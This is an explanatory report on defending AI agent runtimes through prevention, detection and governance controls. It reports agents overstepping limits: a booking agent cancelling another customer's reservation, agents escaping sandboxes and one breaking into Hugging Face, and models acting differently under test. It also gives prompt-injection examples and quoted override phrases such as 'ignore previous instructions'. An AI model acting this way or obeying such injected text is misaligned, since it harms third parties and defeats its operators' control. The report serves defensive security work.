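# Layered defences for AI agent runtimes: prevention, detection and governance

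## What an agent runtime is and what the three layers do

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as sending email, running code or spending money. On its own, the model only produces text. The software around it, called the agent runtime or harness, sends the model its instructions, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, returns the results and repeats until the job is done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples built for programming. Businesses also use agents for work that involves their internal data and services.

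Most controls on an agent sit in or close around the runtime, because it stands between the model and everything else, and they fall into three layers. Prevention stops a harmful action before it takes effect. Detection identifies harmful activity and contains it. Governance determines who may run which agent, under what rules, and who answers for the outcome. It is much less clear how far each layer can be relied on, and the hardest to judge are automated checks that score an agent's text and actions as it runs. An organisation can leave some risks to these checks, but others need limits built into the infrastructure or central control over the whole platform.

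### One task through the loop

An employee might ask an office-supplies agent to order twelve boxes of printer paper from the cheapest approved supplier. The runtime places this request inside a much longer text, the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what goes into the prompt at OpenAI: standing instructions, a description of every tool the model may use, notes on permissions and the local machine, and then the user's message. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The operator can already apply controls at this stage, before the model receives anything, by leaving a tool off the list or filtering the incoming text.

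The model then either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or issues a tool call, a structured request to do something outside the model, in this case to search a supplier's catalogue. The request is only text until the runtime acts on it, so the most useful place in the loop for a control is just before the tool runs. This is an enforcement point, a place in the runtime where the software can still allow an action, deny it, change it or hold it for approval.

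Anthropic's *Agent loop*, the documentation for developers who build on Claude Code, describes controls at this point that include lists of approved and blocked tools, and "hooks", small programs that run before a tool does and can rewrite or refuse the call. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and "typically attempts a different approach", so a rule that blocks one route leaves the model free to try another. *AgentGuard* (2026), an access-control system for agents, moves the decision to a separate server. A small client in the runtime forwards each tool call with its context, the server permits or denies it, and the client enforces the decision. The server can decide by written rules, with the help of a language model, or by asking a person.

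If the call goes through, the runtime executes it within limits set outside the loop: the password or token the agent holds, the network it can reach, and the sandbox (a closed-off part of the computer) where its code runs. These infrastructure controls apply regardless of what the model writes, but they can cover less than they appear to. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool; tools that users add must provide their own guardrails. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions runtime controls actually check, describes a similar gap in gateways, the checkpoints that some companies place on the traffic between a runtime and its tools. A gateway has the full details of each request that passes through it, but the runtime can also start tools as local processes, and the agent's code can open its own network connections, without going through the gateway.

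When the catalogue page comes back, the runtime appends it to the prompt. A control can also be applied here, since Anthropic documents that a hook running after the tool can replace the output before it reaches the model.

The prompt grows with every call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls in a single turn, but the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When space runs short, the runtime compacts the history by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in the process. For example, a spending limit typed into the first message could disappear halfway through a long job. Anthropic advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the runtime sends again with every request. This keeps the rules in the prompt but does not ensure that the model follows them.

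With the prices in its prompt, the model picks a supplier and makes a second tool call to place the order. The cycle repeats until the model answers without calling a tool. The runtime can track turns and spending between steps, and Anthropic lets developers cap both the number of turns and the money spent on running the model, which excludes the price of the paper. The runtime checks the budget only after each response arrives, so the bill can exceed the cap by the cost of that response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop.

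### Why a chatbot's controls are not enough

A chatbot can at worst produce bad text, and a person usually reads it before anything follows, so a word filter is a reasonable main defence. An agent acts without a person reading its output first. *Agentao* (2026), a design for a runtime with built-in policy controls, describes the difference in terms of side effects: agents change files, run commands and call on other agents.

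Agents act with real credentials. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a scenario in which an attacker exploits a procurement agent's access. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In the scenario, a company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts for convenience, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can do everything the agent can, including changing contracts and approving payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's trusted identity. Security engineers call this pattern, where a party with little authority gets one with more authority to act on its behalf, a confused deputy.

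The standard answer is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its present task needs. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for controlling agents at runtime, points out that companies usually assign permissions by role at the start of a session, while an agent may change its goal partway through. In the paper's example, an agent moves from analysing data to configuring systems, which raises the question of whether it should keep its database access. Permissions fixed at the start of the session cannot account for this change.

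Agents also read text from untrusted sources. This exposes them to prompt injection, where the model follows such text as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has given an order to a system they have no access to. The attack has been public since September 2022, when *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) described Riley Goodside's first demonstrations. OWASP, which ranks software security risks, now puts prompt injection at the top of its list for applications built on language models.

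David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection persists by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its commands and data separately, so that it never runs the data. A language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so instructions and data differ only in how the model has learned to treat them. David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and that filters for known phrases are unlikely to work well because an attacker can endlessly reword an attack. This argument is based on how the models work, and training can still make attacks less likely to succeed. Either way, the practical advice is to assume that an attacker who reaches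 the model can use any tool the model can use, and to put the firmest limits on the tools. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, reaches a similar conclusion by treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything runs it.

An agent can also break a rule through a sequence of steps that each comply on their own. Wang and colleagues describe an agent at a financial firm that researches a market, consults a client, assesses the risk and executes a trade without the independent approval that the firm requires between analysis and execution. A check that looks at one tool call at a time will pass all four steps.

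### Injection, error and overreach

Unlike prompt injection, two other kinds of failure can happen without an attacker. The first is ordinary error, such as when the model misreads a figure or fills a gap in its knowledge with something plausible but false. In the second, the agent pursues its assigned task by means its user never approved.

An AI agent clearly overreached at an Australian gym in August 2026, in what Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called the country's first known autonomous AI hack. According to *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (Sharma, 2026), a man named Andrew asked the agent software OpenClaw, running Anthropic's Claude, to book him a gym class. The agent found a flaw that let it reserve classes months further ahead than the system was supposed to allow. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting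 list for another class, and asked whether the agent could move him up. It tested the booking system, discovered that it could cancel other people's reservations, and removed the person at the top of the list, which made Andrew third. It told him exactly what it had done, but could not reverse the change when he told it to. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated the episode as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically meets the goal but defeats its intention.

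No hostile text appears in these accounts, so a filter for injected instructions would have found nothing. A rule that held any change to another customer's booking for Andrew's approval would have caught the cancellation, if somebody had thought to write one. An ordinary authorisation check on the gym's server would also have caught it, but the server had none for cancellations.

The cause of a failure matters less at the enforcement point than earlier in the loop. Suppose the office-supplies agent tries to order 1,200 boxes of paper. It may have followed a hidden instruction on the supplier's page, misread the quantity, or interpreted "cheapest" as the lowest price per box, which falls with volume. A cap on order size would block the order in all three cases, while a filter on incoming text would prevent at most the first.

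### The three layers

That cap is a prevention control. It is also a fixed rule, meaning a check that always gives the same result for the same action and context, without using a model. Other prevention controls use a model's judgement or remove access altogether.

For detection, the company might run a monitor that compares the agent's orders with its usual pattern and pauses the agent when it places a fifth order just under the cap within an hour. The pause is a form of containment, which means restricting, pausing or ending an agent's activity after a warning. Because an agent can act in seconds, detection is of little use without the power to intervene. *OpenClaw PRISM* (2026), which describes a security layer for OpenClaw, rejects detection-only designs, arguing that operators also need explicit enforcement points, records they can audit and a way to recover.

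A governance control for the same agent would be a named owner in the purchasing department who alone can raise the cap or add a supplier. The owner doesn't review individual orders, but the cap is only as effective as the process for setting it, and a supplier list would not restrict an agent that could edit it. Platform governance extends this control to every agent in an organisation by centrally managing which agents exist, what they may use, who owns them and how their rules change.

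Layered defence is much older than AI. Defence in depth began as a military term for successive lines of defence behind the front, and computer security borrowed it for overlapping controls, so that no single failure is enough for a breach. Auditors and security managers have also long sorted controls into preventive, detective and corrective, such as locks, alarms and backup copies respectively. Prevention and detection carry over to agents easily. Correction is weaker, as the gym case showed, because an agent often acts on systems that its owner cannot restore. This report therefore groups containment with detection. It also treats governance, which older schemes tended to classify separately as administrative control, as a layer of its own. Overlapping controls help only where they fail for different reasons. If two models read the same poisoned web page, for example, the same attack may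 work on both.

Other publications group defences differently. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) divides them into phases before, during and after an incident. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) groups them by place in the software, with a core layer that guards memory and tools and a runtime layer that monitors and corrects. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also groups them by place in the software, but adds a governance layer that spans all the others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners arrange their advice by stage in a system's life (design, development, deployment, operation), and note under each stage whether it matters most to developers, vendors or operators. Sorting controls by the job they do, as prevention, detection or governance, makes it easier to ask what is left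 when one of them fails, but a single product can belong to two layers. Product labels don't show which layer a product belongs to. For example, Wang and colleagues call their framework "runtime governance" although most of it detects and contains.

"Evaluation" is the most confusing of these labels because writing about agents uses it in two senses. It can mean a trial run that measures what a model can do, usually before release, which is more clearly called a "capability test". It can also mean a live check, in which a classifier or a second model scores a text, an action or a whole session while the agent works, and the runtime may act on the score. Only the live check belongs to the evaluation layer. It counts as prevention if it can block the action and as detection if it only raises an alarm. A capability test blocks nothing by itself, and a good result may not carry over to live use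 because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn, agents may change their behaviour during a test.

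## Limiting what an agent can reach

Suppose the office-supplies agent has read a poisoned supplier page and now follows an attacker's instructions. The damage it can do depends on its credentials, what the computer running its code shares with other programs, the addresses it can contact and the tools installed for it. Infrastructure controls limit all four, regardless of what the model writes.

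### Identity and credentials

The quickest way to give an agent access is to reuse an existing credential, such as an employee's login or a service account (a login that a company creates for its software). If a purchasing agent shares a service account with a payroll program, the account needs the permissions of both, so the agent can read salaries. The log records only the account's name, so an investigator cannot tell which program placed an order. The company also cannot cut off the agent's access without stopping payroll.

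NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US standards agency, describes lending credentials to agents as already common. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and tying these to the person or system that operates it. An agent that runs on a developer's laptop under the developer's own account does not meet this recommendation, because it acts as the developer and has all of the developer's access.

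*Building secure multi-agent systems on Google Cloud* (Kannan, Sizemore and Herriford) describes a warranty-claims system in which each agent has its own identity. One agent reads the customer's complaint, a second looks up the purchase, and a third arranges the shipping. Only the second can query the purchase database. Google's agent identities last as long as the agent, and their tokens work only from the runtime authorised for that agent, so a thief cannot use a copied token elsewhere.

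Most API keys and tokens work for anyone who holds them, and NIST warns that they often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token works, and a protocol called DPoP makes the sender prove that it also holds a matching private key. Western cyber security agencies recommend both short-lived credentials and a cryptographically secured identity for every agent, according to the trade publication CyberScoop. Expiry does little against an agent that an attacker controls, because the agent can use its token until it expires and then request another.

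When an agent works for a particular person, that person usually delegates access through a standard such as OAuth and never gives the agent a password. In the version Kannan and colleagues describe, the agent has the same permissions as its user. This stops a junior clerk's agent from opening the finance director's files, but it falls short of least privilege, because the clerk can do far more than any single task requires. Newer specifications let an application request authority for a single transaction, or narrow the authority each time one agent passes work to another.

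A stricter method keeps the real credential away from the agent. In *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system for running agents in small virtual machines, the agent holds only a placeholder. When it sends a request, a proxy outside the machine replaces the placeholder with the real key, but only for exact destinations and in one specified part of the request. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) and *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) use similar proxies. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that an approved website may still leak the key by repeating it in its reply. The *Tracekit Box* proxy removes the key from responses to prevent this. The method prevents theft of the key, but other controls are needed to prevent misuse because the agent can still make any request the proxy approves.

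Permissions also stop applying once an authorised agent has read the data. In the warranty system, the agent that reads customers' complaints is the most exposed to hostile text and is supposed to have no access to personal information. The database permissions are correct, but in the workflow that Kannan and colleagues set out, the database agent returns the customer's name and address to the complaints agent, which passes them on to the shipping agent.

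### Isolating the code an agent runs

Many agents write and run code, and a sandbox limits what that code can access. The kernel, the core of an operating system, handles every program's requests for files, memory and network connections. A flaw in the kernel can give a program control of the whole machine, so the main difference between kinds of sandbox is how much of the host's kernel the code can reach.

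The lightest kind of sandbox restricts an ordinary process. Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS let an operator list the files a program may open, and the kernel blocks access to the rest. The program still runs directly on the host's kernel. Prasakis counts the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex among the many products that don't use a separate kernel.

A container gives the code its own view of files, processes and the network, as if it had the computer to itself. But all containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so a single kernel bug can expose them all.

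A user-space kernel sits between the agent's code and the host's kernel. Google's gVisor, the best-known example, is an ordinary program that intercepts the code's requests, handles them itself, and makes its own, more limited requests to the host. An attacker has to get through gVisor before reaching the host's kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and makes sequential file reads about 20 to 40% slower. Users would hardly notice these delays, because the agents already wait 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each response from the model.

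A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. It shares the physical machine and the software that simulates the hardware with the host, so an attacker has to find a flaw in one of these to escape. Firecracker, which Amazon uses to run its customers' code, simulates only a few devices and starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box*. *Sandlock* (2026) argues for lighter tools when an agent runs many tiny scripts, because the set-up work can be out of proportion to a Python script that finishes in 50 milliseconds. Its process-level sandbox is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds.

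None of these measures protects what the operator deliberately shares with the agent. Prasakis's SideKernel runs a coding agent in a small virtual machine but gives it access to the user's current project folder so it can edit the files there, which means it can also destroy them.

Capable agents have also broken out of the stronger kinds of sandbox. Abdollahi and colleagues cite escapes from containers and virtual machines through configuration mistakes and software bugs. They also cite an October 2026 report in which OpenAI described several escapes during training. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes a tester who concluded, after trials with GPT 5.6-Cyber, that an off-the-shelf virtual machine "is not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". OpenAI also found that one of its models often kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox where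 earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent will take over its own virtual machine, including the kernel. A second virtual machine therefore runs the software that enforces the rules, holds the credentials and writes the log, and the processor's hardware keeps the two machines apart. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own and must send every request through the second machine.

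The team measured the slowdown on 12 agent tasks, running each six times. The average task took 91.4 seconds, against 85.7 in an ordinary single-machine set-up, an increase of 7%. Local processing took 33% longer, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Recording every new connection in an outside ledger before opening it added another 4%. These figures are approximate because no commercial processor yet had the necessary Arm security features, so the team used a development board that imitates them in software. The tests measured only speed; the team analysed the design's security but did not test it against an attacking agent.

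A more basic failure is that many people use no sandbox at all. Of the 68 coding agent users who answered Prasakis's survey, 26 were running one and 35 never had. The 33 who had used one complained most often about getting network connections to work and having to set up all their tools again. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal and university contacts and treats the results as an informal signal, though a third of the respondents worked in security and might be expected to take more care than most.

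### Controlling outbound connections

A sandbox with an open internet connection protects the host but does not stop the agent from sending out data it can read. The usual remedy is a default-deny network policy, which blocks all outbound connections except those to approved destinations. In the warranty system, the database agent has no route to the public internet, and the shipping agent can reach only the web addresses of approved vendors, through a proxy.

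A rule on the list that approves a whole website lets the agent both read its pages and post to them. A finer rule can allow reading but refuse posting, or allow only one section of the site. *Sandlock* describes this level of control as missing from common sandboxing tools. The lookup that turns a website's name into a network address also needs a control, because an agent can hide stolen data in the name it looks up. In the design by Abdollahi and colleagues, both lookups and connections go through the machine that enforces the rules.

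An agent whose model runs in the cloud always needs at least one outbound connection. SideKernel has a switch that blocks all outbound traffic except to Anthropic's servers, which Claude needs in order to work. But those servers handle requests from every Anthropic customer, and any popular storage or email service is likewise shared by all its customers. If a company approves a storage service for its own files, a filter that checks only the destination address will also let the agent upload those files to an attacker's account on that service.

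An approved internal service can also give an agent an indirect route to the internet. Suppose a sandbox has no internet access but can contact an internal server that downloads requested software packages from the internet when it doesn't already have them. If the agent can make the server fetch any address the agent chooses, or can take over the server through a bug, it can reach the internet through the server. All the traffic crossing the sandbox's firewall would still be approved. Deciding which services to approve therefore requires checking what each one can reach.

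OpenAI redesigned its research network to limit what an agent can reach after one of its agents escaped and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes controls intended to ensure that compromising one supporting service is not enough to reach the internet. The company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges. It reports "great cost and delays" to its research, including a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models while it strengthened security and expanded monitoring. In mid-August, many projects were still waiting to move to the new environment.

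### Google's refund agent

A design that Google published in August 2026 combines several of these controls. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that reads a return request, writes a short Python script to calculate the refund, records the refund in a database and sends a confirmation. An attacker with a $149 order sends the agent a message telling it to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000, sign off on the transaction and run a script that prints the host computer's environment variables, where programs often keep secret keys.

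Saboo and Dong place three controls outside the model. They reject the simplest fix, a line in the prompt forbidding refunds above the order total, because a prompt injection can override it.

The first is a signature on every database change. Each agent has its own signing key, and the database checks the signature before it accepts a new row. If an intruder later edits a $149 refund to read $10,000, the signature no longer matches and an audit program raises an alert. But this does not protect against the attacker's message. If the message causes the model to record a $10,000 refund, the agent will sign the record with a valid signature.

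The second control runs the agent's Python code in gVisor with no network access, little memory and a five-second time limit. The malicious script can print only the sandbox's own environment variables, because the launch command passes in none from the host. A script that tries to send data to the attacker's server cannot connect.

The third is a gateway that checks messages and database commands against fixed rules. It blocks text containing credit card numbers, secret keys or known attack phrases. It also blocks refunds outside the permitted amount, which makes it the only one of the three that can stop the $10,000 refund itself.

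The published code includes a working launch command for the gVisor sandbox. It only simulates signing, as Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* also notes. For real use, Google recommends a private key that never leaves a secure hardware module. The demonstration instead uses an HMAC, in which the signer and the checker share one secret key. An HMAC can show that somebody has altered a row, but it cannot prove which agent wrote the row, because anyone who obtains the checker's key can sign as the agent. The audit also examines each row separately, so it would miss a deleted row or a duplicate of a valid refund. Abdollahi and colleagues make deletions detectable in their log by linking each record to the one before it.

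The gateway code is the weakest part. It enforces the refund limit by searching for the text "149.00" in any command that updates the orders table. It would block a legitimate refund of $80, and it would allow one of $10,000 if "149.00" appeared anywhere else in the command. The list of attack phrases doesn't match the attack in the article either. It includes "ignore previous instructions" and "10,000.00", while the attacker writes "Ignore all previous instructions" and "$10,000". The accompanying test passes because it uses a differently worded message. A real gateway would look up the order and compare its amount with the refund as numbers. These mistakes don't undermine the principle of enforcing the limit outside the model, but they show that a fixed rule can fail when its condition is badly written.

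### Vetting tools and their definitions

An agent's tools are often third-party software, and they run with whatever access the agent has. Coding agents also install packages as they work. Prasakis mentions a risk peculiar to language models: a model may invent a plausible package name, and the agent may then install malware that an attacker has published under that name.

The basic protection is pinning, which means recording the exact version of a piece of software that someone has reviewed, along with its hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and the runtime refuses any file whose hash doesn't match. SideKernel pins its Linux kernel and basic file system this way, but it installs the latest version of Claude Code when it first starts.

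Kannan and colleagues go further for the warranty system. Google's platform admits a new version of the shipping agent only if an authorised process built it, a record shows how, and a scan found no known flaws rated high or critical. Digitally signed statements confirm each point at deployment, so an intruder who slips a file into storage still cannot run it. The other agents take their Python packages from a collection that Google has vetted. Yet the sample code starts the database tool with a command that names a package but no version and skips the usual request for confirmation. The computer may therefore download whichever release is current, which can bypass much of the vetting.

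Tool definitions also need protection. The runtime places each tool's name, description and parameters in the prompt, so their wording can influence the model just as a web page can. Many agents receive these definitions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The tool's server supplies the definitions and can change them later, even during a session. For example, a supplier-search tool might have a harmless description when the company reviews it, but a month later the server's operator could add an instruction to include the company's price list in every search. If the tool runs on someone else's server, hashing the software installed on the company's own computers won't detect the change.

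To catch changes to a tool's definition after approval, the runtime can store a hash of the approved definition and compare it with the hash of each new copy the server sends. If they differ, the runtime blocks the tool until someone has read the new version. Harmless corrections also trigger the block, so a reviewer has to be available. Publishers can also sign their definitions so the runtime can confirm who published them and that nobody altered them in transit. A company can keep the approved versions in a central list, such as Google's Agent Registry, and Google's gateway blocks tools that are not on it.

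A dishonest publisher can sign a harmful tool definition, since a valid signature shows only where the definition came from. Even when a matching hash shows that a tool's description is unchanged, the server can change what the tool does with the agent's data. Abdollahi and colleagues give a similar warning about the hardware checks in their own system, which can verify the software that a machine started with but cannot prove that the agent is honest or that nobody has compromised the software since.

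### Misuse of permitted access

Nearly all of these controls would have allowed the cancellation that Andrew's agent made at the gym. The agent needed to reach the booking system, so any approved list would have included that system, and the agent didn't need to escape from a sandbox or steal a password.

Abdollahi and colleagues say their system does not guarantee protection against the misuse of authorised services, however secure the barrier around the agent. Kannan and colleagues encounter the same limit with their shipping agent, which has permission to send discount offers. No permission setting can allow reasonable offers while blocking a code for 100% off, so they add a check on the content of the request and require a person's approval for high-stakes actions.

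Narrower permissions can reduce the problem where the other system supports them. If the gym had offered a token that could make bookings but not cancel them, Andrew could have given the agent that. But someone must still know in advance what the agent will need, and an agent is useful partly because it works out the steps for itself. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from NIST, lists as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

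## Checking each tool call against fixed rules

The credential that lets the office-supplies agent order twelve boxes of paper also lets it order 1,200. An operator can limit details such as quantity by putting a policy engine at the enforcement point. This program compares each proposed call with written rules and returns a decision.

### From tool call to decision

The engine needs facts before it can apply its rules. For a paper order, these might be the agent's identity, the employee it works for, the tool, the arguments (twelve boxes, this supplier, this price) and the context, such as the task and what the agent has done so far. *ActGov* (2026), a policy system for agents, builds a record like this before every call. It allows the call only if it falls within the permissions for the task and breaks none of the security rules. Some facts, such as where an argument originally came from,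 are hard to establish with ordinary code, so ActGov has an isolated language model fill them in. If the model gets one of these facts wrong, any rule that uses it may give the wrong result.

A company might have the engine allow orders of up to 20 boxes, deny orders from unlisted suppliers, change express delivery to standard, and hold any order over $500 for a person's approval. Two rules can conflict on the same call, so the engine needs an order of precedence. In *Agentao*, built-in safety checks come before the ordinary rules, and a broad rule that allows a tool cannot override a restriction on the current run.

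The engine has to run outside the model, for the same reason that Saboo and Dong kept the refund limit out of the prompt. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, give the example of A2AS, a security framework that relies mainly on the model to apply its policies. Its designers acknowledge that the model may misread a policy or follow only part of it. Joshi and colleagues built an external engine, AgenticRei, which reduces each call to a subject, an action and a resource, looks up the matching rules, and returns a verdict that the runtime enforces. A prompt injection can still make the model attempt a prohibited action, but the attempt produces only a refusal message.

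AgenticRei also fails closed, meaning that it denies the call if there is any error, timeout or missing rule. If an engine let calls through whenever it crashed, an attacker could get past it by crashing it. But failing closed also means that an outage in the engine stops every agent that depends on it. Speed is less of a problem, since each decision took under 10 milliseconds in early measurements on a single machine. The engine logs the rule behind each decision and a hash of the whole rule set, so an investigator can later tell which version applied.

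### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists studied the limits of such checks long before language models could use tools. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a policy.

A monitor of this kind has access only to the steps the current run has taken so far, so it cannot compare the run with other possible runs or use information about later steps. If the steps so far break the policy, it must halt the program even if a later step would have corrected the violation, because the program might stop before reaching that step. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are policies of the form "nothing bad ever happens". Formally, a policy P is a safety property if every run σ that violates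 P has a finite beginning σ′ such that every continuation of σ′ also violates P.

"Never order more than 20 boxes at once" is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment. "Pay every supplier eventually" is not a safety property, because an agent that hasn't paid yet could still pay later. Halting the agent would only ensure that it never pays. "Pay within 30 days" is a safety property, since the violation happens when the deadline passes, but a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the agent, because a halted agent would still miss the deadline.

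A monitor cannot enforce secrecy exactly either, because it examines only one run. An email leaks a customer's address if a different address would have led to a different email, so identifying a leak requires comparing runs. Schneider notes that monitors intended to prevent leaks enforce a stricter policy, which also rules out some harmless behaviour.

Schneider's monitor would end the run, whereas most agent runtimes return a refusal to the model and let it try something else. Schneider considered this variation and found that it does not let a monitor enforce any additional policies.

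Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002), in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, also let the monitor suppress an action without stopping the program and insert actions of its own. They call a monitor with both powers an edit automaton. Their example is a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. A monitor that can only halt has no good response when a customer picks up apples. Halting the transaction could turn away a customer who was about to pay, but doing nothing could let a thief leave. An edit automaton holds back the action of taking the apples. If the customer pays next, it releases both actions together. Otherwise it issues a warning, and no apples leave the market.

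Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), extended the analysis to programs that may run forever. They proved that edit automata can enforce essentially every safety property that a computer can check, along with some policies that are not safety properties. One such policy requires any program that does anything to eventually run an audit. The monitor stores the program's actions while the program continues as if they had been carried out, then carries them out once the audit happens. The general class consists of policies that an endless run satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings do.

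Edit automata gain this extra power by delaying actions. Bauer and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which the monitor must let each action of a valid run through immediately. If a program can produce any sequence of actions, edit automata that meet this definition, like Schneider's monitors, can enforce only safety properties.

A runtime can delay only some of an agent's actions. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then undo the sending, nor can it insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have. A runtime could hold an agent's outgoing emails until the end of a task, because the agent rarely needs an immediate reply, but it could not delay a catalogue search, because the agent needs the results to choose its next step.

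### A rule that depends on history

Suppose an agent may read customer records and send email outside the company, but may not send outside email after reading a record. Basin et al. (2012) classify history-based access rules like this as safety properties, so a monitor that can only block actions is enough to enforce this one. Schneider's paper illustrates the method with almost the same policy, which forbids sending messages after reading a file.

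The engine needs to track only whether the agent has read a record. It can do this with a state machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. This one has two states, "clean" and "exposed", and starts in "clean".

| Current state | Proposed call | Decision | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Read a customer record | Allow | Exposed |
| Clean | Send outside email | Allow | Clean |
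| Exposed | Read a customer record | Allow | Exposed |
| Exposed | Send outside email | Deny | Exposed |
| Either | Anything else | Allow | Unchanged |

In one run, the agent emails a supplier, reads a customer record and then emails a colleague. The rules allow all three calls. The first leaves the machine in the "clean" state, the second moves it to "exposed", and the third is an internal email, which is allowed in either state.

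In another run, the agent makes the same three calls in a different order. It reads the record, emails the colleague and then emails the supplier. The first call moves the machine to "exposed", the second changes nothing, and the engine denies the third. A rule that checked each call separately would have to treat the supplier email the same way in both runs.

The table is simple, but its terms are hard to define. Schneider warns that a rule against sending works only if the definition of "send" covers every way to send a message. An agent might post to a web form, invite an outsider to a meeting or put the data in a web address it looks up. The state also has to be stored outside the model's prompt, because compaction could erase it there, and it has to follow the data. If the exposed agent can pass a customer's details to a second agent whose state is still "clean", the second agent can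 email them out. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) addresses this with FORGE, a system whose rules can trace a chain of events back through any number of steps and across several agents.

The rule also blocks emails that have nothing to do with the customer. Once the agent has read one customer record, it cannot email a supplier about printer paper. A more precise rule would have to take account of either the task or the data.

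### Rules for one task, and duties that follow from it

A general-purpose assistant may need to send money in one task but not in the next. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system built at Google, uses a language model to write a new policy for each task before the agent starts. The policy specifies the allowed sequences of calls. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first read the list of invoices, and may then pay only Acme and only an amount on the list. Sapien turns the policy into a state machine like the one above, except that each state also stores the results of earlier calls for use in later checks.

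The model that writes the policy receives only the user's request and the tool documentation, so a poisoned web page cannot influence it. Ordinary code then makes most of the decisions. Some policies include a narrow question for a second model, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, and those checks are not fixed rules.

To test the policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker completely controlled the agent, then checked for each attack whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short tasks in banking, travel and office work, the policies ruled out 93 to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. A simple list of approved tools for each task ruled out 83 to 87%. The gap was wider on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, because the attacks there misused tools that the task required.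 Sapien ruled out 65% of 212 attacks there, while the list ruled out 32%.

AgenticRei, which is based on deontic logic (the logic of permission and obligation), can also express duties. Its rules can permit or prohibit an action, attach an obligation to it, or waive that obligation. In one example, a payments agent may not make high-value payments by itself, but approval from a treasury authority overrides the prohibition. The approved payment creates a duty to file a report within 15 days with FinCEN, the US agency that tracks financial crime. A separate rule waives the report for exempt customers. Because the policy states which rule takes priority, the outcome does not depend on the order in which the rules are written.

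Blocking tool calls cannot enforce a duty to act later, such as filing a report after a payment. AgenticRei registers the duty before it returns the payment result, tracks the deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it, but the agent still has to file the report. An engine that could insert actions might file the report itself if it had the necessary information and credentials.

### Tracking where data came from

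Information-flow control attaches labels to data and bases each decision on them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that uses two kinds of label. One marks data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it.

When data is combined, its labels are combined too. If any source is untrusted, the result is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both. Nobody can reliably trace which part of a prompt influenced a model's output, so by default the output gets the combined labels of the entire prompt.

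FIDES then applies two basic rules. An agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data, and it may send information only to people who are allowed to read it. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. Once that email is in the prompt, the first rule blocks the forwarding, but it also blocks the summary the user asked for.

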